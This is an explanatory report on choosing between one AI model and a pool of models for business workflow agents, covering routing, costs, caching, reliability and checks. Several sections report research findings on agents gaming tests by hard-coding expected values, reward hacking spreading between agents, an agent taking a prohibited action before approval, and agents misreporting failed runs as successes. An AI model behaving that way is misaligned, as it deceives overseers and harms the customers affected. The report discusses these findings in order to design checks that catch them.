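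With GPT-5.4 in every role, this system solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 59.1% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler single-agent harness, so the gain cannot come from mixing models. Gupta and colleagues found that the benchmark's public version contains future changes to the code, which raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. Some of the gain may come from this leak, because a harness that explores the repository more thoroughly could benefit more from it.

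### Training a model to direct the others

A company can also train the planner instead of writing its instructions by hand. The planner attempts many jobs, choosing which model to call and what to ask it. A grader scores each result, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Router-R1 is trained this way. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues on a "puppeteer" that directs other agents. The puppeteer's gains came from compact patterns in which work returns to earlier agents.

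For workflow agents, this training needs a large supply of simulated jobs, because an agent that issues hundreds of wrong credits early in training cannot practise on real accounts. AutomationBench can serve as the simulator, with the share of checks passed as the reward. Shepard and Salimans trained models on it and tightened the scoring after the models found ways to score well without doing the job properly. For example, checks for unwanted emails stop an agent from passing by emailing everyone in the company. A planner rewarded for closing invoice disputes could similarly learn to grant every customer's request.

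The company should also compare a trained planner that directs several models with a single model that has had the same training. If the single model is untrained, the planner may do better because of its training on that kind of task rather than because it uses several models.

### Separating the sources of a gain

A new multi-model agent usually changes the models, the harness and the number of attempts at once. Comparisons that change fewer of these show which matters most.

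| Comparison | What differs | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with only the tools each task needs, against the standard search (Shepard and Salimans) | Tools | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in three isolated roles, against mini-SWE-agent (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues) | Harness | +8.3 |
| Best team on financial analysis, against one agent (Kim, Gu and colleagues) | Division of work | +28.2 |
| Three-agent team in customer service, against one agent (Yang and Shi) | Division of work | −28 |
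| Mixed teams with a lead agent, against the stronger model in every role (Kim, Gu and colleagues) | Models | −12.6 |
| Mixed debating teams, against the stronger model in every role (Kim, Gu and colleagues) | Models | +2.0 |
| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback, against Opus 4.8 alone (Artificial Analysis) | Models | +0.1 |
| Oracle over Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against Opus 4.7 (Shepard and Salimans) | Models and number of attempts | +6.7 |

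The rows come from different tasks, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, the largest gain from using different models came from an oracle with two attempts at each task. Real systems with different models gained at most two points, while changes to tools, harness and division of work had much larger effects, both positive and negative.

A company can separate these effects in its own system with three tests, each with the same token budget and number of attempts:

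1. Run model A alone in the existing harness.
2. Run A in every role of the new harness.
3. Run the mixed pool in the new harness.

Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 66% with the new harness, and then to 68% when the other models are added. The harness accounts for six of the eight percentage points, so the company could keep most of the gain while buying only one model.

### The case for one model with one context

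A single agent with one continuous history has access to everything it has read at every step. If it opens the March chat while looking for something else, it still has the information about the eleventh seat when it calculates the credit. A summary can preserve that fact only if whoever writes it knows in advance that it will matter.

Yang and Shi cite a theoretical version of this argument by Tran and Kiela. It holds that, with a fixed reasoning budget, a single agent that uses its context perfectly is at least as efficient with information as any division of the work among several agents. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

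A single agent is also easier to improve. The company can tune its prompts and tools to one model, and a simple design seems to be enough. Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded 61 of 66 scores that developers published for their models, using a plain single-agent loop. When a better model appears, the company can replace the old one without redesigning the handovers. On AutomationBench, choosing perfectly between April's two leading models would have raised the pass rate from 9.9% to 16.6%, while switching to one new model in December raised it to 56.3%.

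The theoretical argument assumes that a model uses its context perfectly, but real models can lose track of facts in a very long history. An agent may also keep relying on its own early mistake, which is why isolated testing can help with software. The same model can address both weaknesses by reviewing the work in a fresh context, without the first agent's summary, so a different model isn't required.

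That review is most useful just before the agent changes something. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of customer service agents in which one wrong change to the records cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while lookup mistakes had little effect. They also cite a verifier that raised the chance of succeeding in all four runs by 6 to 12 percentage points on airline tasks.

In the Harlow dispute, model A would do all the work up to a draft credit of $400. A reviewer would then receive the draft, the customer's email and permission to search the records and the chat. If the reviewer found the eleventh seat, A would correct the credit to $200 before any money moved or email went out. The company can first try A as the reviewer and then B, and pay for B only if it catches more wrong credits than A without blocking more correct ones.

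## What one model costs against several

The price of a run is only part of what a workflow agent costs. The company also pays for checking results, for the time people spend waiting and for the engineers who build and maintain the system. Dividing the total by the number of successes gives the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = (runs + checks + delay + engineering) / tasks solved.

The total includes failed runs, because providers charge for tokens whether or not the task succeeds.

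### The 200 tasks with prices

Suppose a run costs $1.00 with A, $0.80 with B and $0.20 with C, and the company has a free check that is never wrong. The last column of the table adds $10 for each unsolved task, the cost of having an employee do it.

| Option | Cost of runs | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Total if employees do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | $40 | 90 | $0.44 | $1,140 |
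| C, then B | $128 | 135 | $0.95 | $778 |
| C, then B, then A | $193 | 160 | $1.21 | $593 |
| A alone | $200 | 120 | $1.67 | $1,000 |
| All three on every task | $400 | 160 | $2.50 | $800 |

In the full cascade, C attempts all 200 tasks for $40 and solves 90. B attempts the other 110 for $88 and solves 45, and A attempts the last 65 for $65 and solves 25. The cascade costs $7 less than A alone and solves 40 more tasks.

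C alone has the lowest cost per solved task, but it leaves 110 tasks unsolved. Whether the company should add more models depends on what a solved task is worth to it. Adding B to C costs $1.96 for each extra task solved, and adding A after that costs $2.60. If a solved task is worth $2, the company should add B but not A.

The cascade is cheap mainly because C is cheap. If a run of C cost $0.24 or more, the cascade would cost more in total than A alone. Retrying A cannot match the cascade's cost per solved task, because a second run on A's 80 failures would raise A's total cost to $280, or $1.40 per solved task even if every retry succeeded.

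The cascade spends $80 of its $193 on the 40 tasks that no model solves. In practice this share may be higher, because agents tend to use more tokens when they fail. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. All eight models solved 230 issues, and all eight failed on 100. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens per issue on the shared failures than on the shared successes, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Capping spending per run would reduce this waste but also stop some slow runs that were about to succeed.

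### Checks, waiting and engineering time

The cascade produces 375 answers to check, while A alone produces 200. If each check costs k dollars, the cost per solved task is (193 + 375k)/160 for the cascade and (200 + 200k)/120 for A. The cascade is cheaper if a check costs less than $0.68. If the company would otherwise use A's work unchecked, that limit falls to about $0.20, although this comparison ignores the damage from A's unnoticed mistakes.

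The best order also depends on the cost of a check. C, B, A is cheapest when a check costs less than $1, and C, A, B is cheapest between $1 and $2.20. Above $2.20 the cheapest order is A, B, C, because C fails often and each failure wastes a check. If an employee's check costs $5, even the best cascade costs $12.19 per solved task, compared with $10.00 for A alone. Each of the 40 extra tasks it solves then costs $18.75, so the company would save money by giving A's failures to an employee for $10 each.

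When a model does the checking, the cost depends on how much it reads. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), so reading an 80,000-token record of another agent's work costs $0.64, which would use up almost all of the cascade's advantage. Reading a 3,000-token summary of the task and the proposed change costs about $0.02. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, recommends the shorter reading for code reviews, because a change to a program is much smaller than the material an agent reads to produce it. However, the summary may omit something essential, such as Harlow's eleventh seat.

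Letting the cheap model check its own work saves the cost of a reviewer but can be unreliable. Mane tried this with a coding task where an honest agent would have reported a failing test. In 10 of 13 set-ups, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value directly into the code.

Running all three models at once can be worth the extra money because it saves time. If each run takes five minutes, the cascade takes 9.4 minutes per task on average, and 15 minutes for each of the 65 tasks that reach A. Running all three in parallel takes five minutes per task. Over the 200 tasks, it costs $207 more than the cascade and saves 875 minutes, so it is worthwhile if an hour of waiting costs the company more than about $14.

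Engineering time matters most when there are few tasks. Suppose the cascade takes ten days to build at $800 a day, for a total of $8,000. It saves 3.5 cents per task in run costs, which would cover the $8,000 only after about 229,000 tasks. If employees do the unsolved tasks at $10 each, the cascade saves about $2.04 per task and pays for itself after about 3,900 tasks. Changing a model or prompt can add more engineering work. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Distillation* that prompt tuning slows development and that fine-tuning takes days of training and commits a team to a fixed design.

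### Paying to read the same text again

A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness sends it the whole history each time. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. By the last step, the history contains 59,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 1.7 million tokens in total. Bai and colleagues found that an average coding-agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly because of this repetition.

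Providers reduce the cost with a prompt cache. A model calculates intermediate values for each token it processes, and the provider can store these values for a few minutes. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored values and calculates new ones only for what follows. The provider then charges less for the repeated part.

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). In the 50-step example, input would cost $13.80 without caching and about $0.81 with a perfect cache, excluding any extra charge for writing to the cache.

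Long jobs in practice show a similar pattern. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) simulated caching for 600 published runs of coding agents, which typically took 60 to 134 steps depending on the model and harness. The cache supplied 98.6% of the input tokens, so charging the uncached price for all of them overestimated the cost by a factor of about seven. This assumes a nearly perfect cache, and at 75% cache efficiency the factor falls to 2.4.

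Re-reading cached input can be the largest part of the bill, even at a discount. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached input cost more than fresh input, output or cache writing in every phase of the work. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) describes an engineer's own logs, in which cached input made up 67% of the cost over 8,002 steps with Claude Fable 5.

Recent price cuts have probably reduced the share of cost that goes to re-reading. Fable 5.1 lowered the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, which would halve the engineer's bill and reduce that share to about a third. In October, Anthropic halved the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) estimates that this makes most agent work with Sonnet about 20% cheaper, which implies that re-reading fell from about 40% of the cost to about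 25%.

The number of steps still has a large effect on total cost. In Kumar's data, it accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and doubling the steps multiplies the cost by about 2.3. Some of this relationship is automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of its steps' costs. But cost rises faster than the number of steps because each step's input includes all the earlier steps.

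A low price per token does not guarantee a cheap run. On the same issues, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on average. When a model attempted the same issue four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Spending more did not reliably improve results, since in the expensive runs the model often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

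An agent's advance estimate of its own cost is only a rough guide. The models' predictions of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe predicts the cost of a new task more successfully, and that a better task description can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. The most reliable figures for comparing A, B and C are the average bills from a trial on the company's own tasks.

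### Losing the discount after a switch

One model cannot use another's cached values, so a model that takes over halfway through a job has to read the whole history at the uncached price. Kumar shows that handing over a single step makes reading the history cheaper only if the new model's uncached price is lower than the old model's cached price.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output per million tokens, a quarter of Fable's. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports that cached input for Sonnet costs $0.10. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices starting at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The table applies these prices to one step of a task in which Fable has done all the work so far. The step has an 80,000-token history, and the model writes 500 tokens.

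| Model that takes the next step | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 continues | $0.016 | $0.020 | $0.036 |
| Sonnet 5.5 takes over | $0.160 | $0.005 | $0.165 |
| Haiku 5.5 takes over | $0.008 | less than $0.001 | $0.008 |

Using Sonnet for this one step costs more than four times as much as continuing with Fable, but a permanent switch can still save money. Once Sonnet has its own cache, each step costs about $0.013, or $0.023 less than with Fable, so the company recovers the extra cost of the switch after about six more steps. This estimate excludes the charge for writing the new cache and assumes that Sonnet needs no more steps than Fable would.

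Some published savings from routing individual steps leave out the cost of reprocessing the history when the model changes. Kumar calculates that switching for one step to a model with a fifth of the strong model's input price appears to save 80%, but loses money when cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price. He also notes that AgentRouter, which reportedly saves 71.8%, was tested on jobs of only 4 to 12 steps, and that its paper specifies only output prices. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) also warns that reprocessing the history can outweigh the advantage of a cheaper or more capable model.

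Short jobs are less of a problem. *Switchcraft* (2026) tested a router that chose a model at every turn of tool-calling tasks, with a separate cache for each model. Choosing only once, at the start, cost 19% less but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Keeping the current model for as long as the router predicted it would succeed cost 7.3% more than choosing again each turn. On a test that executed every call, the router scored 72.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% at 3.8 times the cost.

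A router can also account for what each model still has cached. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a router that estimates how much of the prompt each candidate has cached, including a model last used several turns earlier. Returning to that model may require processing only what has been added since, if the provider has not yet deleted the cache.

Another way to keep the discount is to give the cheap model only a small part of the job, such as summarising one long tool result, while the main model keeps its history and cache. Kumar found that summarising nearly every tool result saved 11% to 19%, but cutting the results short saved as much. The typical result had fewer than 300 tokens, so there was little to gain from summarising it. Kumar did not test whether cutting results short made the agents less successful.

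These costs affect the 200-task cascade only if the models share a history. When B and A start each task afresh, they build their own caches and the total remains $193. If they must read what the previous model did, for example because it has already changed customer records, the cascade has 175 takeovers. At $0.64 each, the price of 80,000 fresh tokens for Fable, they raise the total to $305, or $1.91 per solved task. Using A alone is then cheaper, at $1.67 per solved task. The two options cost the same per solved task when a takeover costs about $0.42.

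### Running every model on Terminal-Bench

Fowler and colleagues calculated the cost of running all 21 of their models on every task in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark and keeping a successful result. They used January 2026 prices and assumed a free judge that never makes mistakes. The cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the pass rate.

| Option | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
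|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one run | 40.8% | $2.61 | $6.39 |
| All 21 models, one run each | 57.4% | $12.29 | $21.41 |
| All 21 models, ten runs each | 74.2% | $122.89 | $165.62 |

Each extra task solved costs about $58 when moving from the best model to one run of every model, and about $658 when moving from one run of each to ten. These prices make sense only for tasks where a success is very valuable and a program can recognise it. The comparison also leaves out the cheaper alternative of running the best model several times, since $12.29 would pay for four or five runs.

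Fowler and colleagues note that trying the models in sequence and stopping at the first success would cost less. A perfect router would save far more, matching the best model's 40.8% for about $0.25 per task, or 90% less. Real routers usually fall well short of that.

### A cheap model with better instructions

Better instructions may provide some of the saving attributed to routing. Nambiar (*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, 2026) adapted the instructions for a set of banking tasks to each model's failures. One of his set-ups also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on held-out tasks at three budget levels and reports matching a frontier model at about 7% of its inference cost.

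That figure excludes developer time. If the frontier model costs $1 per task, the saving is $0.93, so $8,000 of development would pay for itself after about 8,600 tasks. A bank handling millions of similar requests could recover that cost quickly, while a company with a few hundred a month would need years. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

### Who routes, and what it means for the labs

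Routing has become a large business. Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which offers access to about 400 models, for more than $8 billion, according to Mills's *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). Meta is reportedly building a competitor, and Ramp, which sells its own router, claims average savings of 40%. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) describes how Revolut made open models on its own servers the default for coding work and kept frontier services for exceptions. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* gives a reason besides cost, arguing that a business must be able to replace any model that becomes unavailable. Routing threatens the labs' profit margins because customers can move each task to the cheapest supplier. The five most popular models on OpenRouter in August were all open, and Mills attributes a fall in average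 token prices since May to labs cutting prices to win back customers. But the head of Factory AI, a routing company, told Mills that routers also bring the labs more users and more work.

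## How reliable the combined system is

A cascade of C, B and A solved 160 of the 200 tasks with a check that never erred, but that figure comes from a grid with only one run per task. A company using such a system also needs to know how often the system succeeds again on a task it has solved, and how many wrong results it delivers as finished.

### Once, every time and step by step

A model that completes a task in 80% of its runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5, or 0.8⁵). A company gets close to 99.97% only if it has a way to detect failed runs.

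A check also lets a pool of models improve consistency. Suppose model A completes a task 80% of the time, model B completes it 70% of the time, and they fail independently. With a perfect check, a cascade that calls B whenever A fails succeeds 94% of the time, and it succeeds on five runs in a row 73% of the time. Without a check, the system can't detect when A has failed and B should be called.

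The same multiplication applies to the steps of one job. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the job's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. A job with twenty steps succeeds 67% of the time if each step has a 98% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance. This rule underestimates the job's chance of success when an agent can notice and repair mistakes, or when failures cluster in the same difficult jobs.

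Using a perfect model for one of the 20 steps would raise the job's success rate only from 67% to 68%. Checking every step would raise it to 92% if the checks caught four out of five failed steps before they took effect and retries succeeded 98% of the time.

### Measurements on business tasks

τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of its retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight.

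In May 2026, Toloka published a much larger measurement, covering 75,172 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 tasks in settings such as airline operations and a bank's HR desk (De la Gueronniere, 2026, *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*). A program checked each run by comparing the final database with an expert's answer. GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort had the highest pass^5, at 52%. For every model except three that scored close to zero, pass^5 was 11 to 23 percentage points below the single-run pass rate.

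De la Gueronniere designed the benchmark. The article promotes it to companies that deploy agents and to labs that could train on its findings, so Toloka benefits if the failures look serious. De la Gueronniere calls the 52% a "soft number". On 187 tasks, at least 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the expert's, and removing these tasks raises the leading models' scores by 12 to 14 points.

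On a slightly smaller set of tasks, the best model passed 48% in all five runs, and an oracle that picked the best of the six leading models for each task reached 69%. The winner's curse still inflates this gap, even with five passes required. If six models each had an 80% chance of passing a task on each run, a given model would pass all five runs 33% of the time, but at least one of the six would do so 91% of the time. Choosing the best model for each domain gained only 1.6 points.

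*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each run started from a fresh copy of the records.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
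| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass rate, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt is nearly twice as high for Opus 5. Opus 5 is therefore the better choice for a company that has no good way to check whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 become more attractive if the company has a good check and can undo failed attempts.

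The table also contains some evidence for pooling the models. Opus 5 never solved 106 of the tasks and GPT-5.4 never solved 45, so GPT-5.4 must have solved at least 61 of those 106 in one or more runs. Twenty more runs of Opus 5 would probably solve few of these tasks. But GPT-5.4 may have solved some of them only once in 20 runs, in which case using it as a backup would take many runs.

The newest models show a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday among colleagues played by other models. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs and 50.0% in all three. It solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others, and on half of these it did something the task prohibited in a failing run. In one such run, it offered an advertiser a replacement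 slot before the sales manager had approved it.

Real customers also rarely send the same request 20 times. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore measures consistency over ten different cases of each of 33 task types. A tool-calling agent, tested with four models, completed at least one case of 33% to 55% of the types, depending on the model. It did not complete all ten cases of any type with any of the models.

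### The 200 tasks with an imperfect check

Suppose the company's check accepts every correct result but also 20% of wrong ones. In the C, B, A cascade, C solves 90 tasks and gets 110 wrong. The check accepts 22 of these, and the other 88 tasks go to B. B solves 36 of them, the check accepts about 10 of B's wrong results, and about 42 tasks go to A. A solves 16, and the check accepts about five of A's wrong results. The remaining 20 or so go to employees.

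The cascade therefore solves 142 tasks and delivers about 38 wrong results as finished. These errors are silent because nobody knows the tasks need more work. The table compares this cascade with A alone and with a cascade that starts with A.

| Option | Cost of runs | Tasks solved | Silent errors | Tasks left for employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $200 | 120 | 16 | 64 |
| C, then B, then A | $152 | 142 | 38 | 20 |
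| A, then B, then C | $258 | 150 | 30 | 20 |

The cascade has more silent errors because it starts with a model that is wrong more often, and because each further attempt is another chance for the check to accept a wrong result. Putting A first removes only the first cause.

The best choice depends on what a silent error costs. If employees do the remaining tasks at $10 each, the C, B, A cascade is cheaper than A alone as long as a silent error costs less than about $22. For a cascade that starts with A, the limit is about $27. A missing note in a chat channel may cost less than that, but a wrong payment or a confidential email sent to the wrong customer can easily cost more.

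If the check accepts more than about 48% of wrong results, the C, B, A cascade solves fewer tasks than A alone, because too many of the tasks C gets wrong never reach a better model.

### Measuring what the check accepts

Many convenient checks are unreliable. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many a simpler check would have marked as complete. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge finished workdays without the benchmark's detailed checks.

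| Check | Share of failed runs it accepts |
|---|---|
| The agent ends with a clear final message | 85% |
| The agent has also changed at least one record | 81% |
| The last tool response also contains no error | 67% |
| A model judges the workday without detailed checks (four of five judges) | 62–78% |

In 39% of the failures that the model judges missed, they described the forbidden act but approved of it. The agents' own reports are no more reliable. In Toloka's data, 16 of the 18 models reported success at nearly the same rate in failed runs as in successful ones.

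To measure false acceptances, a company needs results that it knows are wrong:

1. Collect wrong results from every model in the pool, using tasks that a careful person has graded.
2. Add planted mistakes. For the Harlow invoice, these could be a $400 credit, a duplicate credit, and a correct credit with no note to finance.
3. Run the check on all of them without revealing which are wrong.
4. Divide the number it accepts by the total, separately for each model and each kind of mistake.
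5. Run it on correct results too, to find out how many it rejects.

Barres and colleagues tested their own checks by writing 690 deliberately wrong paths, about seven per task, and confirming that each one failed the checks written to catch it. A company that plants mistakes in this way should include missing actions, because when Toloka's agents got a required customer notification wrong, 86% of the errors were failures to send it.

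A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a check accepts wrong results. If it accepts 10 of 50 wrong results, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Once the system is in service, the company can also audit a random sample of accepted results, but this measures the share of accepted results that are wrong, which depends on the models as well as the check. In the example, that share is 12% with A alone and 21% with the C, B, A cascade, although both use the same check.

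Retries may not reveal a mistake that the check missed. On Toloka tasks that GPT and Claude models sometimes passed but failed more than once, all the failed runs contained the same wrong value in about 74% of cases. A check that accepts this value once will probably accept it again.

### Outages, versions and data

A pool can keep a workflow running when a provider has problems. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of trouble that affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models at once, so a backup from the same provider might have failed too. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) records a 32-minute incident that affected only Haiku 5.5, so another Claude model could have taken over.

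Combining models from two providers makes a system more available only if the models can replace each other. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other. If either model can do the whole job, the workflow is unavailable 0.01% of the time. If one model plans and the other carries out the plan, the workflow is unavailable about 2% of the time, roughly twice as often as with a single provider.

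A tested backup also helps when a provider withdraws a model. But a pool of three models goes through more withdrawals and updates than a single model. If each model changes four times a year, the system changes 12 times, and every change can affect the prompts, the router and the check.

The combined system also behaves less consistently, so two customers with the same complaint may get different decisions because different models handled them. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on cases where the agent should stop than on cases where it should go ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. Models may also coordinate less well with other models than with copies of themselves. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, and all of them scored lower on coordination than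 the average of their members' single-model teams, by 3.3 points on average. Five of the six still had almost the same total score.

Debugging a combined system takes longer because an investigator must first find out which models worked on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that even one model can reach the same result by different routes, which complicates compliance audits. With a pool of models, the log also needs to record each model's version and settings, and the router's version.

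More providers may also receive the company's data. If all three models work on the Harlow dispute, three providers get the contract and emails. A router sends each job to only one of them, but the company still has to approve all three in advance, including a backup it hardly ever uses. It has to compare where they store data, how long they keep it and whether they train on it. An open model on the company's own servers avoids adding another provider.

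### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also copy each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade special treatment of the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected value for that input.

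The first 14 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' latest programs, each automatically labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

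Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A cascade may create the same risk if it shows B a result from C that the check rejected. Starting B from the original request avoids this, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record stops cheating from spreading.

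Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did so if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

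Switching to a new agent limited the effect. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Vaid's experiments show that models react differently to the same example. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models one at a time, every OpenAI model cheated more often, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rates were 17% and 58%. Vaid did not run live teams of different models, so the experiments do not show whether a mixed team would have cheated less.

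In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating passes from one model to another. They trained small open models that learned to fool a badly protected test program, then gave other models three of the resulting programs as references. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its own programs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. The Claude models were more susceptible than GPT-5.5, the opposite of Vaid's pattern, so a company can't judge a model's resistance by who developed it. GPT-5.5 also cheated in 14.5% of cases when its first attempt had failed and it could revise the program using the test results.

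Cheating can also distort how a pool divides and combines its work. In the same study, several models that assigned tasks chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it, because its record of passed tests looked better. A router trained on a weak check could learn the same preference. When another model merged four agents' programs, cheats often survived if no honest program had passed the tests, but almost never if one had. An honest, capable member can therefore protect the final result. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew the program had passed the tests. A reviewer should therefore judge the work before seeing the test result.

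Other studies give little reason to expect that mixing models alone prevents copying or shared mistakes. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), small open models adopted their peers' answers about as often in mixed teams as in teams made of copies of a single model. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that mixed teams still amplified particular code vulnerabilities and biased hiring decisions.

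### Upkeep

The company has to repeat its tests because an update can break tasks that used to work. Toloka compared four pairs of model versions, and every update broke some tasks that the older version had passed reliably. These made up between 0.6% and 2.0% of the shared set. One update broke 14 tasks and fixed 14, so the total score stayed the same. Updates seldom fixed tasks that the older version had failed in all five runs. Larger jumps between models probably can fix such tasks, since AutomationBench scores rose sharply during 2026.

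A workable routine has five parts:

1. Rerun the task set whenever a model, prompt, tool or check changes, with several runs per task. Compare the results task by task, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with paired statistical tests, because gains on some tasks can hide losses on others.
2. Measure the check's false acceptances again. A new model may make mistakes that the old planted examples don't cover.
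3. Add recent failures from real work to the task set, and keep some tasks aside so that nobody tunes the system to them.
4. Run the best single model on the same tasks every time, including any new model that might replace A.
5. Send some real jobs to the backup model regularly, so that an outage is not its first test.

Comparing the pool with a single model shows any loss in success rate as well as any saving in cost. For example, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own test, its router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but had a success rate ten points lower.

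Retesting the models with five runs of the 200 tasks also costs $1,000 for A, $800 for B and $200 for C. If each model changes four times a year and the company retests it each time, it spends $8,000 a year for the pool, or $4,000 for A alone, excluding the cost of paying people to read the results.

The company should decide in advance when it will stop using the pool. Suppose a new model, D, costs $1.00 per run and solves 150 of the 200 tasks. With the 20% check, D alone produces 10 silent errors and leaves 40 tasks for employees. The C, B, A cascade costs less to run and leaves fewer tasks for employees, but D has the lower total cost once a silent error costs more than about $9. The company can then use D for every task and keep one model from another provider as a tested backup.
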